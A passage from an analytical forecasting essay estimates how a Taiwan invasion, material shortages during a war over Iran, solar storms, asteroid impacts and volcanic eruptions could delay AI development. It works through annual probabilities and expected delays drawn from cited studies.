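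The prices imply that if no invasion happens by the end of 2027, the chance of one in 2028 or 2029 is (37 − 22)/78, or 19%, a hazard rate of about 11% a year. At that rate, the chance of an invasion between the start of 2027 and the end of 2029 is about 27%. A forecaster in December 2026 who used the original 37% would be including the risk from months that had already passed without an invasion.

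Even 11% may be an overestimate, since the post's author thought the price for 2027 was a bit too high and had bet against it. But the odds of a more limited conflict were higher on other markets.

The risk also depends on other wars, so it is not independent from year to year. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* suggests that a long war over Iran could give China an opportunity, noting that the US had moved missile defenses from South Korea to the Gulf.

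Estimates of the recovery time vary widely. The Taiwan post cites one report that expects other companies to catch up with TSMC in 20 months, and a discussion in which world microprocessor production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Given the experience in Arizona, 20 months looks optimistic for rebuilding TSMC's volume, although factories that were nearly finished when the war began could open within that time. A 15-year slump seems possible only if the surviving companies fail to expand much, despite very high prices for anything they can make.

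The delay to AI equals the recovery time multiplied by the share of compute growth lost during that time. Halving growth for 20 months would delay AI by ten months, and losing three-quarters of growth for five years would delay it by almost four years. Both results assume that horizons grow in proportion to compute. If compute matters half as much, the delays shrink to five months and about two years. A reasonable range is therefore five months to four years for milestones that AI would have reached after the recovery period. Milestones that it would have reached within months of the invasion would slip much less, because the installed chips would still be there.

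It is less clear whether the US or China would lose more. The US would lose more new chips, because its companies depend heavily on TSMC. China would keep its own chip factories unless they were bombed, but they are not very competitive, and China also relies on Taiwan for much of its compute. The US would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. The Taiwan post concludes that the US might keep much of its lead because it has the Arizona factory, Intel and more chips already installed. A commenter on the other forum post thinks that losing Taiwan could instead leave the two countries roughly level.

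The disagreement is partly about timing. America's larger stock would matter most in the first year or two. After that, the balance would depend on which country expanded its own production faster, and nobody has modeled this well.

China might also gain from Taiwan's factories without destroying or capturing them. The Taiwan post describes a possible blockade that ends with the US loosening its export controls, or letting China use TSMC's technology, as part of a settlement. That might delay AI development little overall but greatly change the balance between the US and China. Capturing the factories would probably help China less, because much of TSMC's advantage is in the knowledge of its engineers, who might refuse to cooperate.

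### The 2026 war over Iran

The war over Iran tested the supply of chipmaking materials. In March 2026 Iran struck a gas facility in Qatar, and the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed to shipping. Qatar is a major source of helium, a byproduct of natural gas processing that chipmakers use to cool equipment and silicon wafers. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Taiwan's chipmakers got nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

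CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reported that the world still faced a helium shortage seven months after the strikes. CBS News' *It's not just oil* described how the war also disrupted aluminum supplies.

By July, Asian buyers had adapted by getting more of their helium from the United States (Yu, 2026, *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*). Estimates of the effect of losing a material should allow for such substitution, which can start well before the original supplier recovers. Substitution also leaves chipmakers dependent on a new supplier, so the next shock may come from a different place.

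The energy shock exposed AI developers' chip supply more than their data centers. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so the closure of the strait put its chip factories at risk. Most of the leading American developers' data centers are in the US, which was far from the fighting and produces much of its own gas. The war therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a shock destroys a large part of the installed stock of AI chips.

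AI progress did not slow visibly. Capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Even the low end of that range would be an acceleration, and more than half of the period fell after the strikes on Qatar. METR's 3.6-month doubling time, measured in November on public models from several companies, also suggests that progress did not slow.

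Progress might have been even faster without the war, but nobody can observe that. Chips also take months to make, package and install, so a drop in production in the summer of 2026 would mostly reduce the number installed in data centers in 2027. The safest conclusion is that a shortage of one material, with other suppliers available, did not cause a large delay within eight months. Losing TSMC's factories would be a far greater shock, because no other company could take over most of their work.

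### Shocks that speed AI up

An emergency can also bring a milestone forward, so even the direction of its effect is uncertain. The Taiwan post considers what would happen if American or Chinese leaders first took powerful AI seriously during a war. It predicts secret government projects modeled on the Manhattan Project, with little room for safety research. It also predicts attacks on chip factories and data centers, and says the two sides might sabotage each other badly enough to delay AI significantly.

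During a chip shortage, much of any emergency funding would only raise prices. A government could get faster results by redirecting existing chips from other uses. Suppose a company uses 40% of its compute for research and the rest to serve customers. An order to use 80% for research would double its research compute within days. If research compute normally doubles every year, this would make up for a year without new chips. But the company could do this only once, and it would lose most of its revenue.

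Military demand may speed up general AI progress less than the size of its budget suggests. One commenter on the Taiwan post expects AI to let drones find their targets without an operator guiding them through a cable. Armies would pay a great deal for this narrow ability, but the engineers building it would not be working on more general systems. Military spending brings general AI milestones closer mainly when it pays for new chip factories, power plants and data centers that other AI projects can use later.

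Governments could also speed up AI development by removing restrictions. In a war, they might suspend safety rules or abandon an agreed pause because they feared the enemy would ignore it. Forecasts that assume no disruption usually mention only events that would slow AI down, so readers cannot tell whether a wartime crash program would count as a disruption.

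## Estimate the risk from solar storms

A solar storm would slow AI development mainly by cutting off electricity. Published estimates of how often a very severe storm occurs mostly agree to within a factor of four. Experts disagree far more about how long the blackout would last, with estimates ranging from hours to many months, and the delay to AI depends mostly on its length.

### From the Sun to a transformer

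A solar storm often begins with a flare, a burst of light and X-rays that reaches Earth in eight minutes. The flare can disrupt radio but does not harm power grids. The threat to grids comes from a coronal mass ejection, a cloud of charged gas and magnetic field that the Sun may throw off at the same time. The cloud usually takes a couple of days to arrive.

If the cloud's magnetic field points south, it connects with Earth's field and transfers a great deal of energy to the space around the planet. This energy drives strong electric currents high in the atmosphere, which change the magnetic field at ground level within minutes. By Faraday's law, the changing magnetic field produces an electric field in the ground, which geophysicists measure in volts per kilometer (V/km).

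Love explained at the National Academies workshop that where rock conducts electricity poorly, a power line gives the current an easier path. The current enters and leaves the line through the transformers' ground connections. An electric field of 5 V/km can produce about 1,000 volts along a 200-kilometer line. Even 30 V/km produces only 3 volts across a 100-meter building, so the chips in a data center should survive.

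Grid current alternates at 50 or 60 cycles a second, and a solar storm adds a current that changes so slowly that it is almost direct current. During half of each cycle, the added current saturates a transformer's iron core, meaning that the core cannot be magnetized any further. Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024) explain in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* that the transformer then heats up, which ages its insulation and can ruin the whole unit. The transformer also draws much more reactive power, which the grid needs to hold its voltage steady. If the voltage falls too far, protective switches disconnect equipment and the grid can collapse before any transformer has burned out.

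In March 1989 a storm brought down the Hydro-Québec grid in this way. About six million people lost power, most of them for around nine hours, but direct damage to equipment came to only $6.5 million.

### Satellites and undersea cables

Charged particles from solar storms age satellites' solar panels and disrupt their electronics. Storms also heat the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows satellites in low orbits. SpaceX lost 38 of 49 Starlink satellites to this drag after a launch in 2022, according to Physics Today's *Geomagnetic storms could get worse than we thought*. In May 2024 the loss of satellite navigation cost American farming $500 million, according to *A worst-case solar storm could knock out satellites, GPS and power grids*. AI training depends very little on satellites, so losses like these would barely affect it.

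Solar storms do not disturb the light that carries data through undersea cables, but they can induce voltages in the power line that runs inside each cable and supplies the repeaters that boost the light. *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne and Angling, 2026) takes 3,000 volts along a cable as the worst case, based on a 1958 storm that induced 2,650 volts between Scotland and Newfoundland. Designers leave a margin for such voltages, but an extreme storm could still damage repeaters and force costly repairs at sea.

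Some studies have predicted much worse damage by assuming that cables carry currents as large as those in power grids. Hapgood and colleagues reject this assumption because a cable's power line has a much higher resistance. Damaged cables would hurt companies that serve customers overseas, but training inside one data center could continue.

### The record since 1859

Scientists usually rank storms by the Dst index, which tracks the magnetic field near the equator in nanoteslas (nT). A more negative value means a stronger storm. *Extreme solar events* (Cliver, Schrijver and colleagues, 2022) gives the minimum hourly values for the first four storms below.

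| Storm | Dst | Some effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 1859 | −949 ± 30 nT | Telegraph failures, sparks and fires |
| February 1872 | About −1,000 nT, partly inferred from auroras | Auroras unusually close to the equator |
| May 1921 | −907 ± 132 nT | Fires in New York railway stations |
| March 1989 | −589 nT | Québec blackout, damaged transformer in New Jersey |
| May 2024 | −292 nT for a whole day, so not comparable | No damage to Britain's grid |

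The last figure was the largest one-day value in 22 years and comes from *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (Wilkerson, Weigel and colleagues, 2025).

The older values are uncertain. Estimates for the 1859 storm, often called the Carrington event after the astronomer who saw the flare, have ranged from −625 to −1,760 nT. During the 1872 storm, the needle in Bombay was about to run off the scale, so observers inserted a magnet to bring it back and lost about 15 minutes of data near the peak.

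Earth was also lucky in July 2012, when a large eruption left the far side of the Sun and missed us. One model suggests that it could have produced a storm of −1,182 nT if it had hit Earth under the worst conditions.

### Drawing a rate from a handful of storms

The simplest way to estimate the risk is to count past storms. Two storms since 1859 appear to have passed −850 nT, a common threshold for an event of that strength. Two in 167 years is a rate of 1.2% a year. But the 1859 storm should not count, since researchers chose that starting date because of it.

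Two storms in 167 years give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 7.2 for the expected number over that period. If the expected number were 0.24, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more storms, and if it were 7.2, only a 2.5% chance of seeing two or fewer. Dividing by 167 gives a rate of 0.15% to 4.3% a year, or a chance of roughly 1% to 35% per decade.

Old reports of auroras extend the record further back. Cliver and colleagues estimate that storms in 1582, 1730 and 1770 reached between −690 and −780 nT. Three other storms since 1582 passed −850 nT. Three in 444 years is a rate of 0.7% a year, with an interval from 0.14% to 2%. This rate is probably a little low, since early observers must have missed some storms.

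If great storms occur at a constant rate, a long quiet spell does not raise the chance of one next year, so these figures don't mean that one is "overdue". Roodman (2015) concluded in *Geomagnetic storms* that the most worrying extrapolations in such warnings misrepresented the historical record.

### Why the tail matters so much

Extreme-value statistics uses the smaller storms as well. An analyst picks a threshold u, fits a curve to the storms beyond it, and extends that curve to strengths that instruments have rarely or never recorded. Treating Dst as a positive number, the standard formula for the chance that a storm beyond u also exceeds x is

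(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail behaves like a power law and very large storms remain possible. As ξ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential and the chance of a storm falls much faster with its size. If ξ is negative, storm size cannot exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

Cliver and colleagues report two fits by Gopalswamy that show how much the choice of curve matters. The exponential fit puts the 100-year storm at −603 nT and the 1,000-year storm at −845 nT, so storms become ten times rarer for every extra 242 nT. The power-law fit puts them at −774 and −1,470 nT, so storms become ten times rarer for every 1.9-fold increase in strength.

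To compare the two tails fairly, we can start both from the frequency of storms like the one in 1989. *Magnetic storms and geoelectric hazards* (Love, Bedrosian and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such storms occur about once every four solar cycles, or 44 years.

| Storm strength | Average wait, exponential tail | Average wait, power-law tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −589 nT | 44 years | 44 years |
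| −850 nT | About 530 years | About 160 years |
| −1,760 nT | About 3 million years | About 2,200 years |

The tails differ by a factor of three at −850 nT and by more than a thousand at −1,760 nT. The heavier tail fits the historical record better. If the 1,000-year storm were −845 nT, the chance of three or more storms at least that strong since 1859 would be less than one in a thousand.

*A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) estimates a ceiling of about −851 nT, using data from 1957 to 2014. The measured values for 1859 and 1921 both exceed it, although the estimate has a wide margin of error. Some physicists have also thought that Earth's response levels off when the solar wind is strongest. Physics Today reported that this could partly be a statistical artifact. If measurement errors make some gusts look stronger than they were, Earth will seem to respond less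 than it should. Forecasters should therefore not rely on a ceiling.

### Published estimates

Hapgood and colleagues put the chance of a storm as strong as the one in 1859 at 3–12% per decade, citing Pete Riley, Jeffrey Love and others. The 12% comes from Riley (2012). The table also includes a result from *Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms* (Yermolaev, Lodkina and colleagues, 2012) and several that Cliver and colleagues collected.

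| Estimate | Storm | Average wait | Chance per decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Love, 2012, counting one event | −1,760 nT | 159 years | 6% |
| Yermolaev and colleagues | −1,760 nT | About 500 years | 2% |
| Love and others, 2015, lognormal, maximum likelihood | −850 nT | 88 years | 11% |
| Love and others, 2015, lognormal, least squares | −850 nT | 278 years | 4% |
| Riley and Love, 2017, power law from 1957 | −850 nT | 49 years | 18% |
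| Riley and Love, 2017, power law from 1964 | −850 nT | 97 years | 10% |
| Riley and Love, 2017, lognormal | −850 nT | 333 years | 3% |

Small choices of data and method can greatly change the estimated risk. Riley and Love's estimate of the average wait doubled when they left out seven years of data, which included the end of the most active solar cycle on record. In the 2015 work, two ways of fitting the same kind of curve gave estimates that differed by a factor of three.

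A 250-year storm has about a 4% chance of occurring in any decade, which is near the bottom of the usual range. The US Geological Survey (2025) quotes Love describing storms like the one in 1859 as "100-year-type events", though three years earlier he had called them statistically 500-year events. A reasonable central rate is 0.7% a year, with a range from 0.3% to 1.3%.

The rate also varies over the roughly 11-year solar cycle. The Sun passed its latest peak around the end of 2024, so the average rate probably overstates the risk somewhat for milestones expected before the early 2030s. Any reduction in the rate should be modest, because the 1921 storm came almost four years after a peak.

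### What a 250-year storm would do to the American grid

A study in *AGU Advances*, which Eos summarized on September 4, 2026, estimates that a solar storm of a size expected once in 250 years would cut power to as many as 5 million Americans and more than 135,000 businesses. The estimated cost is $1.81 billion a day, including $980 million in direct losses. For a 100-year storm, the estimates are 3.5 million people without power and $1.22 billion a day. A preprint of the study describes the method and gives slightly higher figures.

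Oughton and colleagues reconstructed the electric fields from storms between 1985 and 2024, then fitted a lognormal curve to the peaks at each site to estimate rarer ones. They applied those fields to a model of 10,464 substations and 16,256 transmission lines. They ran many simulations with different assumptions about transformers' age and wiring to estimate how many substations would fail. They then assigned people and businesses to the nearest substation and used a model of trade between industries to add suppliers' losses.

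The strongest fields were around the Great Lakes and along the northeastern coast. A substation was more likely than not to fail in parts of the Upper Midwest, including Wisconsin and Minnesota, and in parts of the coastal Northeast.

Oughton and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they count only failures from overheating and leave out voltage collapse and cascading blackouts. But some of their assumptions raise the estimate. They assume that every site experiences its peak field at the same moment, which would not happen in a real storm. Their definition of failure also includes a protective switch tripping by mistake, which an operator might fix within hours.

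The test against real measurements also gave mixed results. For the storm of May 2024, the correlation between modeled and measured currents in the Tennessee Valley ranged from 0.02 to 0.70 across sites. At the worst site, the model did far worse than guessing the average current. The national total may still be about right, but there is little reason to trust the results for individual substations.

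A 2017 study by Oughton and others assumed blackout zones containing 8% to 66% of the US population. The new study calculated that blackouts would affect about 1.5%, but it left out cascading failures. The effect of a real storm could fall between the two.

The preprint estimates daily losses but not how long the power would stay off. At $1.81 billion a day, a three-day outage would cost about $5 billion and a six-month outage about $330 billion.

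### Where the data centers are

Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, is in one of the regions more exposed to solar storms. EC&M's *Geoelectric Hazard Map Exposes Potential Vulnerability to Power Grid* reported high geoelectric hazard in the northern Midwest and in the Piedmont, the belt of resistive rock east of the Appalachians. Space Weather Archive's *Mapping a Magnetic Superstorm* (2022) gives modeled peak electric fields for the 1989 storm of 21.66 V/km in Maine and 19.02 V/km in Virginia, but less than 0.02 V/km in Idaho.

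*Mapping a Carrington storm* (Love, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a storm as strong as the one in 1859 would produce an electric field of up to 30.30 V/km in Virginia, with a 68% confidence interval from 19.44 to 47.20. Elsewhere in the state, the estimate is 0.05 V/km, about 600 times weaker. The risk to a particular data center therefore depends heavily on where in Virginia it is, as well as on the power lines that supply it.

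| Data-center area | Exposure |
| --- | --- |
| Northern Virginia | High nearby, but very uneven |
| Southeastern Wisconsin, where Microsoft chose to build one of its largest AI sites | High in much of the state |
| Chicago | Lower local fields, because the rock in Illinois conducts well, but close to exposed parts of the Midwest |
| Dallas and Abilene, Texas | Outside the worst regions, though surveyors had yet to cover much of the state in 2022 |
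| Inland Oregon and Washington | Probably low, as in much of the West |

A storm could therefore shut down a large minority of American AI compute while leaving much of the rest running. It would probably do less harm to chip production in Taiwan, because Taiwan is much closer to the magnetic equator, where induced currents are usually weaker.

### Warning times

Astronomers can usually see an eruption a day or more before it reaches Earth, but they can't reliably tell which way its magnetic field points. Spacecraft between Earth and the Sun measure the field only when the erupted material passes them, typically less than an hour before it reaches Earth.

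*Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (Microsoft Research, 2026) describes a machine-learning system that predicts, 30 to 60 minutes ahead, where damage is likely. That is too late to bring in spare transformers, but operators could use the forecast to decide which parts of the grid to protect first.

Operators can use the earlier, vaguer warning to start extra power plants and prepare to reroute electricity. Once they know more, they can change how the grid is connected or temporarily cut demand. Love said in 2022 that operators had no plans to turn the grid off. A shutdown could save transformers, but it would guarantee the blackout operators were trying to prevent, and the storm might turn out to be harmless.

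An AI company needs much less time, since it can save the state of a training run and start its backup generators within half an hour. But if many data centers disconnected at once, the sudden drop in demand could destabilize the grid, so they would need to coordinate with the grid operator.

### Months or hours without power

FJehn (2025), in *Auroras, space weather and the threat to critical infrastructure*, found that damage assessments "differ wildly". A 2008 US National Research Council report included an estimate of $1 trillion to $2 trillion in first-year costs and a recovery lasting 4 to 10 years. Lloyd's, the insurance market, suggested in 2013 that outages could last up to two years, according to Power Magazine. The Casualty Actuarial Society quotes Lloyd's cost estimate as $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion.

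These long recoveries would happen only if a storm destroyed many large transformers at once. The US imports most of its large transformers, and they are hard to transport. Hapgood and colleagues say Britain can replace one in a month or two if it has a spare, but needs much longer if it has to order one. Love warned in 2025 that an intense storm could be "far more hazardous" than the power industry is prepared for.

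However, the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group, has suggested that crews could install temporary transformers within days and run them until permanent ones arrived. The US Geological Survey expects disruption to last days or weeks in the worst case. Britain now keeps more spare transformers than it used to.

The physics also gives some reason to expect a short blackout. The strongest spikes last only one to five minutes, which limits how hot a transformer can get, although weaker ones continue for hours or days. An early grid collapse also protects transformers by disconnecting them, as happened in Québec. The danger may be greater if the grid stays up and its transformers run hot throughout the storm.

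The 1989 storm damaged a high-voltage transformer in New Jersey but caused no lasting national power shortage. Love and colleagues expect a repeat of the 1859 storm to produce electric fields about 55% stronger than in 1989. That could destroy considerably more transformers, but a blackout lasting years across half a continent would take far more damage than the 1989 storm caused. Short regional blackouts are more likely. No study estimates the chance that a storm of this size would instead cause outages lasting months in regions with many data centers. About 15% seems reasonable, and anything from 5% to 50% is defensible.

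### The yearly rate and the delay

A blackout of a few days would delay AI by days at most, so it does not count here as disrupting AI development. Multiplying the central rate of 0.7% a year by a 15% chance of disruption gives about a 0.1% chance each year of a storm that disrupts AI development. The low values give about 0.02%, and the high values give about 0.6%.

If progress is proportional to the compute in use, the delay is the share of compute lost multiplied by the length of the outage. Losing a quarter of compute for four months delays progress by one month, and losing a third for nine months delays it by three. In a very bad case, developers would lose half their compute for a year, a delay of six months. New data centers would also have to compete with damaged grids for transformers. If that halved the growth of compute for the same year, the delay could increase by as much as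 six months.

Companies could shorten all these delays by moving research to unaffected sites and serving fewer customers.

| | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly rate of a storm that disrupts AI development | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Delay if it happens | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |

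## Estimate the risk from asteroids and volcanic eruptions

Much of the research on asteroids and supervolcanoes is about whether one could end civilization. AI forecasters need a much lower threshold, because an event could halt chip exports for a year while leaving almost everyone alive. Such events are far more common than extinctions, so extinction estimates would understate the risk of disruption.

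### Why the threshold decides the number

A 2022 US law defines an existential risk as one that could result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), published in response to that law, covers supervolcanoes and impacts by asteroids and comets. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse* considers only catastrophes much larger than COVID-19. Losing TSMC's factories probably wouldn't meet any of these thresholds, but it could delay AI by years.

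How often asteroids hit Earth depends mostly on their size. The first, second and last columns below come from the National Academies' *Finding Hazardous Asteroids Using Infrared and Visible Wavelength Telescopes* (2019).

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Chance per year | Likely damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25–30 m | 80–180 years | 0.6–1.3% | Minor |
| 50 m | 1,500 years | 0.07% | Local, like a very large nuclear bomb |
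| 140 m | 20,000 years | 0.005% | Regional or national |
| 300–500 m | 64,000–130,000 years or more | At most 0.0008–0.0016% | Continental |
| 1 km | 520,000 years | 0.0002% | Global, with many millions dead |
| 10 km | 120 million years | 0.0000008% | Human extinction |

An impact that could devastate a country is about 6,000 times as likely as one that would kill everyone.

Volcanologists rank eruptions on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), where each step at the upper end means at least ten times as much ejected material. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, gives the average intervals between eruptions for VEI 6 and VEI 7. For VEI 8, Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the average interval is roughly 5,000 to 48,000 years.

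| VEI | Material ejected | Average wait | Chance per year | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | At least 10 km³ | 50–100 years | 1–2% | Pinatubo, Philippines, 1991 |
| 7 | At least 100 km³ | 500–1,000 years | 0.1–0.2% | Tambora, Indonesia, 1815 |
| 8 | At least 1,000 km³ | About 17,000 years | 0.006% | Taupō, New Zealand, about 25,000 years ago |

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcano at about 1 in 10,000 over a century, or 0.0001% a year. Eruptions like Tambora's are 1,000 to 2,000 times as frequent as that. Not all of them would disrupt AI, but a forecaster who used Ord's number would leave them all out.

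### How surveys lower the asteroid risk

Astronomers can predict an asteroid's path decades ahead, but nobody can predict a solar storm or an eruption that early. Objects tracked well enough to rule out an impact in the next century add nothing to the risk over that period. The long-run frequency of impacts stays the same, but the remaining risk for the century comes almost entirely from undiscovered objects.

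Surveys have found most of the largest near-Earth asteroids. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counted 874 wider than 1 kilometer and estimated that about 50 more remained to be found. If the missing 5% are as likely to hit Earth as the others, the chance of an impact by an asteroid this large falls from 1 in 520,000 a year to about 1 in 10 million.

NASA had found 11,373 near-Earth objects larger than 140 meters and estimated that 14,000 remained, so about 55% of the risk was left. Congress had told NASA to find 90% of these objects by 2020, but the agency had found about 45% by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

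*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) lists estimates of the total yearly chance that an asteroid larger than 140 meters hits Earth. They range from about 0.001% to 0.05%, but the three latest, including the paper's own, differ by only about a factor of two. Nugent and colleagues simulated the paths of 5 million asteroids over 150 years, and three hit Earth. Multiplying the rate per asteroid by an estimated population of 22,800 gives 0.009% a year. The other two recent studies give 0.004%. The difference could easily be chance, because with only three simulated impacts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.002% to 0.03%. The lower estimate is the better one to use, and excluding known asteroids reduces it to about 0.002% a year.

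The remaining search will take more than a decade. NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for the heat of asteroids too dark to see easily in visible light. Its planned launch has slipped from 2026 to 2028, and the telescope will then need 10 to 12 years to meet the 90% goal. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has already begun a survey and should find many near-Earth asteroids sooner, according to Supercluster's *The Vera Rubin Observatory Might Accidentally Save the World*.

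Astronomers have found only a small share of the more than 300,000 asteroids around 50 meters wide. They also miss some larger ones. They discovered asteroid 2020 LD, which is between 50 and 200 meters wide, only after it had passed closer to Earth than the Moon is, in June 2020. Large comets from the outer solar system could appear with only a few months' warning.

With enough warning, a space agency could try to push an asteroid off course. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened that orbit by 33 minutes. The *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre reports that the first close-up images show a huge crater. Deflecting an asteroid of that size away from Earth would take years to decades of notice, so deflection would not help against one discovered less than a month before impact.

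### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 meters wide, on December 27, 2024. A month later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued a formal warning. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of an impact on that date at 1.3%.

NASA's estimate of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth reached 3.1% on February 18, 2025, the highest it had ever recorded for an object that large. New observations lowered the estimate to 1.5% the next day, and another night of observations lowered it to 0.28%, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). By February 24 it was 0.004%, and IAWN ended its notifications about the asteroid with *Final Notification* (2025).

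The estimate rose because the orbit was becoming clearer. Astronomers knew only that on December 22, 2032 the asteroid would be somewhere in a long, thin strip of space that included Earth. The chance of an impact was roughly the share of the strip that Earth covered. Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide, so if every position were equally likely, the strip would be about 980,000 kilometers long at a 1.3% chance and about 410,000 kilometers long at 3.1%. Each set of observations shortened the strip, so Earth covered a larger share of it, until the strip no longer reached Earth and the probability dropped sharply.

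ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) says impact probabilities often rise and then fall like this. If the estimates are sound, about 97 of every 100 asteroids given a 3.1% chance of impact will miss, and the probability for the other three will climb towards 100%, so the fall doesn't show that 3.1% was too high. The average across all 100 stays at about 3%, so a forecaster should not have expected the probability to keep rising just because it had been rising.

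Earth was safe from asteroid 2024 YR4, but the chance that it would hit the Moon rose to 4.3% after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid in May 2025. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) examined what debris from a lunar impact might do to spacecraft near Earth. Telescopes on the ground could not see the asteroid again until 2028, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026).

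Astronomers found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might detect asteroid 2024 YR4, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that the new measurements ruled out a lunar impact, as well as any impact on Earth in the next 100 years. The asteroid will miss the Moon by 21,200 kilometers, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*.

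At the peak, someone with an AI timeline should have changed almost nothing. The possible impact sites ran from the eastern Pacific through northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia. They did not include Taiwan or the main American data centers, and blast damage would have reached at most about 50 kilometers. Suppose that 1% of impacts along that path would have delayed AI by a year, which is generous. The expected delay was then

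3.1% × 1% × 365 days = 0.11 days

or less than three hours. Any milestone due before December 2032 would have been unaffected, and companies near the impact site would have had years to move their chips.

The sensible response was to wait for more observations. In February 2025, IAWN decided to issue another formal notice if the chance of impact rose above 10%, the agreed threshold for planning preparations on the ground (IAWN, 2025). A forecaster could have revisited the question at the same threshold.

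### From impacts to AI disruption

Asteroids around 50 meters wide hit Earth often enough to matter, but each damages too small an area to be likely to disrupt AI development. A circle with a radius of 50 kilometers covers about 1/65,000 of Earth's surface. Even if AI development depended on 50 separate areas of that size, the chance of such an asteroid hitting one would be about 0.00005% a year.

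An asteroid wider than 140 meters could do much more damage, but most would land in the ocean or far from any chip factory, and the National Academies no longer consider tsunamis from impacts a serious global hazard. If one in ten impacts of this size disrupted AI, the 0.002% annual risk from undiscovered asteroids would mean a 0.0002% annual risk of disruption. Counting only undiscovered asteroids wider than 1 kilometer gives a low estimate of 0.00001% a year. The high estimate, 0.005% a year, uses Nugent and colleagues' rate and assumes that every impact above 140 meters would disrupt AI.

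An impact that destroyed Taiwan's factories would delay AI progress about as much as a severe war there. One that ruined harvests worldwide for several years could delay it by a decade. A reasonable range for the delay is six months to ten years, with a central estimate of two years.

### How often eruptions like Tambora's happen

Geologists estimate eruption rates partly from volcanic deposits on land, but erosion, the sea and later eruptions have destroyed or covered many of them. Ice cores provide a second record. Large eruptions send sulfur high into the atmosphere, and some of it falls on Greenland and Antarctica, where each year's snow preserves it. Ice cores had long shown that a huge eruption took place around 1257, but researchers did not identify the volcano, Samalas in Indonesia, until 2013.

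In *Nature* in 2022, Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani used ice-core evidence to estimate a one-in-six chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or larger this century. That is about 0.18% a year, close to the top of Samotsvety's range.

The dispute is over how well sulfur indicates an eruption's size. Some moderate eruptions release a lot of sulfur, and an eruption near the ice leaves a stronger signal than an equally large one farther away. For example, the 1783 Laki eruption in Iceland produced mostly lava flows and was not a VEI 7 explosion, but it left a very large sulfur spike in Greenland. Counting every big spike as a big explosion would therefore overestimate the rate, though the rate would be too low if based only on known deposits.

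Historical counts leave the annual rate of such eruptions uncertain. Samalas and Tambora are the two clearest cases since the year 1000, which suggests a rate of 0.2% a year, with a 95% interval from 0.02% to 0.7%. Samotsvety also estimated the rate from the time since Tambora and got 0.48%, but that method uses a single eruption, so it deserves less weight. A central rate of 0.15% is reasonable, and an error of a factor of two would matter less than the uncertainty about how such an eruption would affect AI.

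### Climate, food and transport

The sulfur from a large eruption forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight for a year or more. After Tambora, much of Europe and northeastern North America had a "year without a summer" in 1816, with failed harvests and food riots. Pinatubo, a smaller eruption, cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius.

Cooler weather would threaten AI mainly through food shortages and the political response to them, since it would not stop a data center. Exporting countries might keep their grain, which would hurt importers such as Taiwan. Samotsvety points out that the world now produces far more food than it did in the past, but still gives a VEI 7 eruption a 5–30% chance of causing disruption wide enough to kill a million people.

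Volcanic ash can also damage jet engines. In April 2010 a fairly small eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace for about six days and led airlines to cancel around 100,000 flights. Finished AI chips usually travel by air because they are light and valuable, so ash over East Asia would delay them, though companies could truck or ship them to an open airport. Eruptions can disrupt shipping too. In 2021 floating pumice from an undersea eruption clogged harbors in Okinawa.

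### Moderate eruptions in bad places

In *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Mani, Erwin and Johnson argue that the risks from large eruptions and asteroid impacts have grown. Neither has become noticeably more frequent, so the increase must come from what they could damage.

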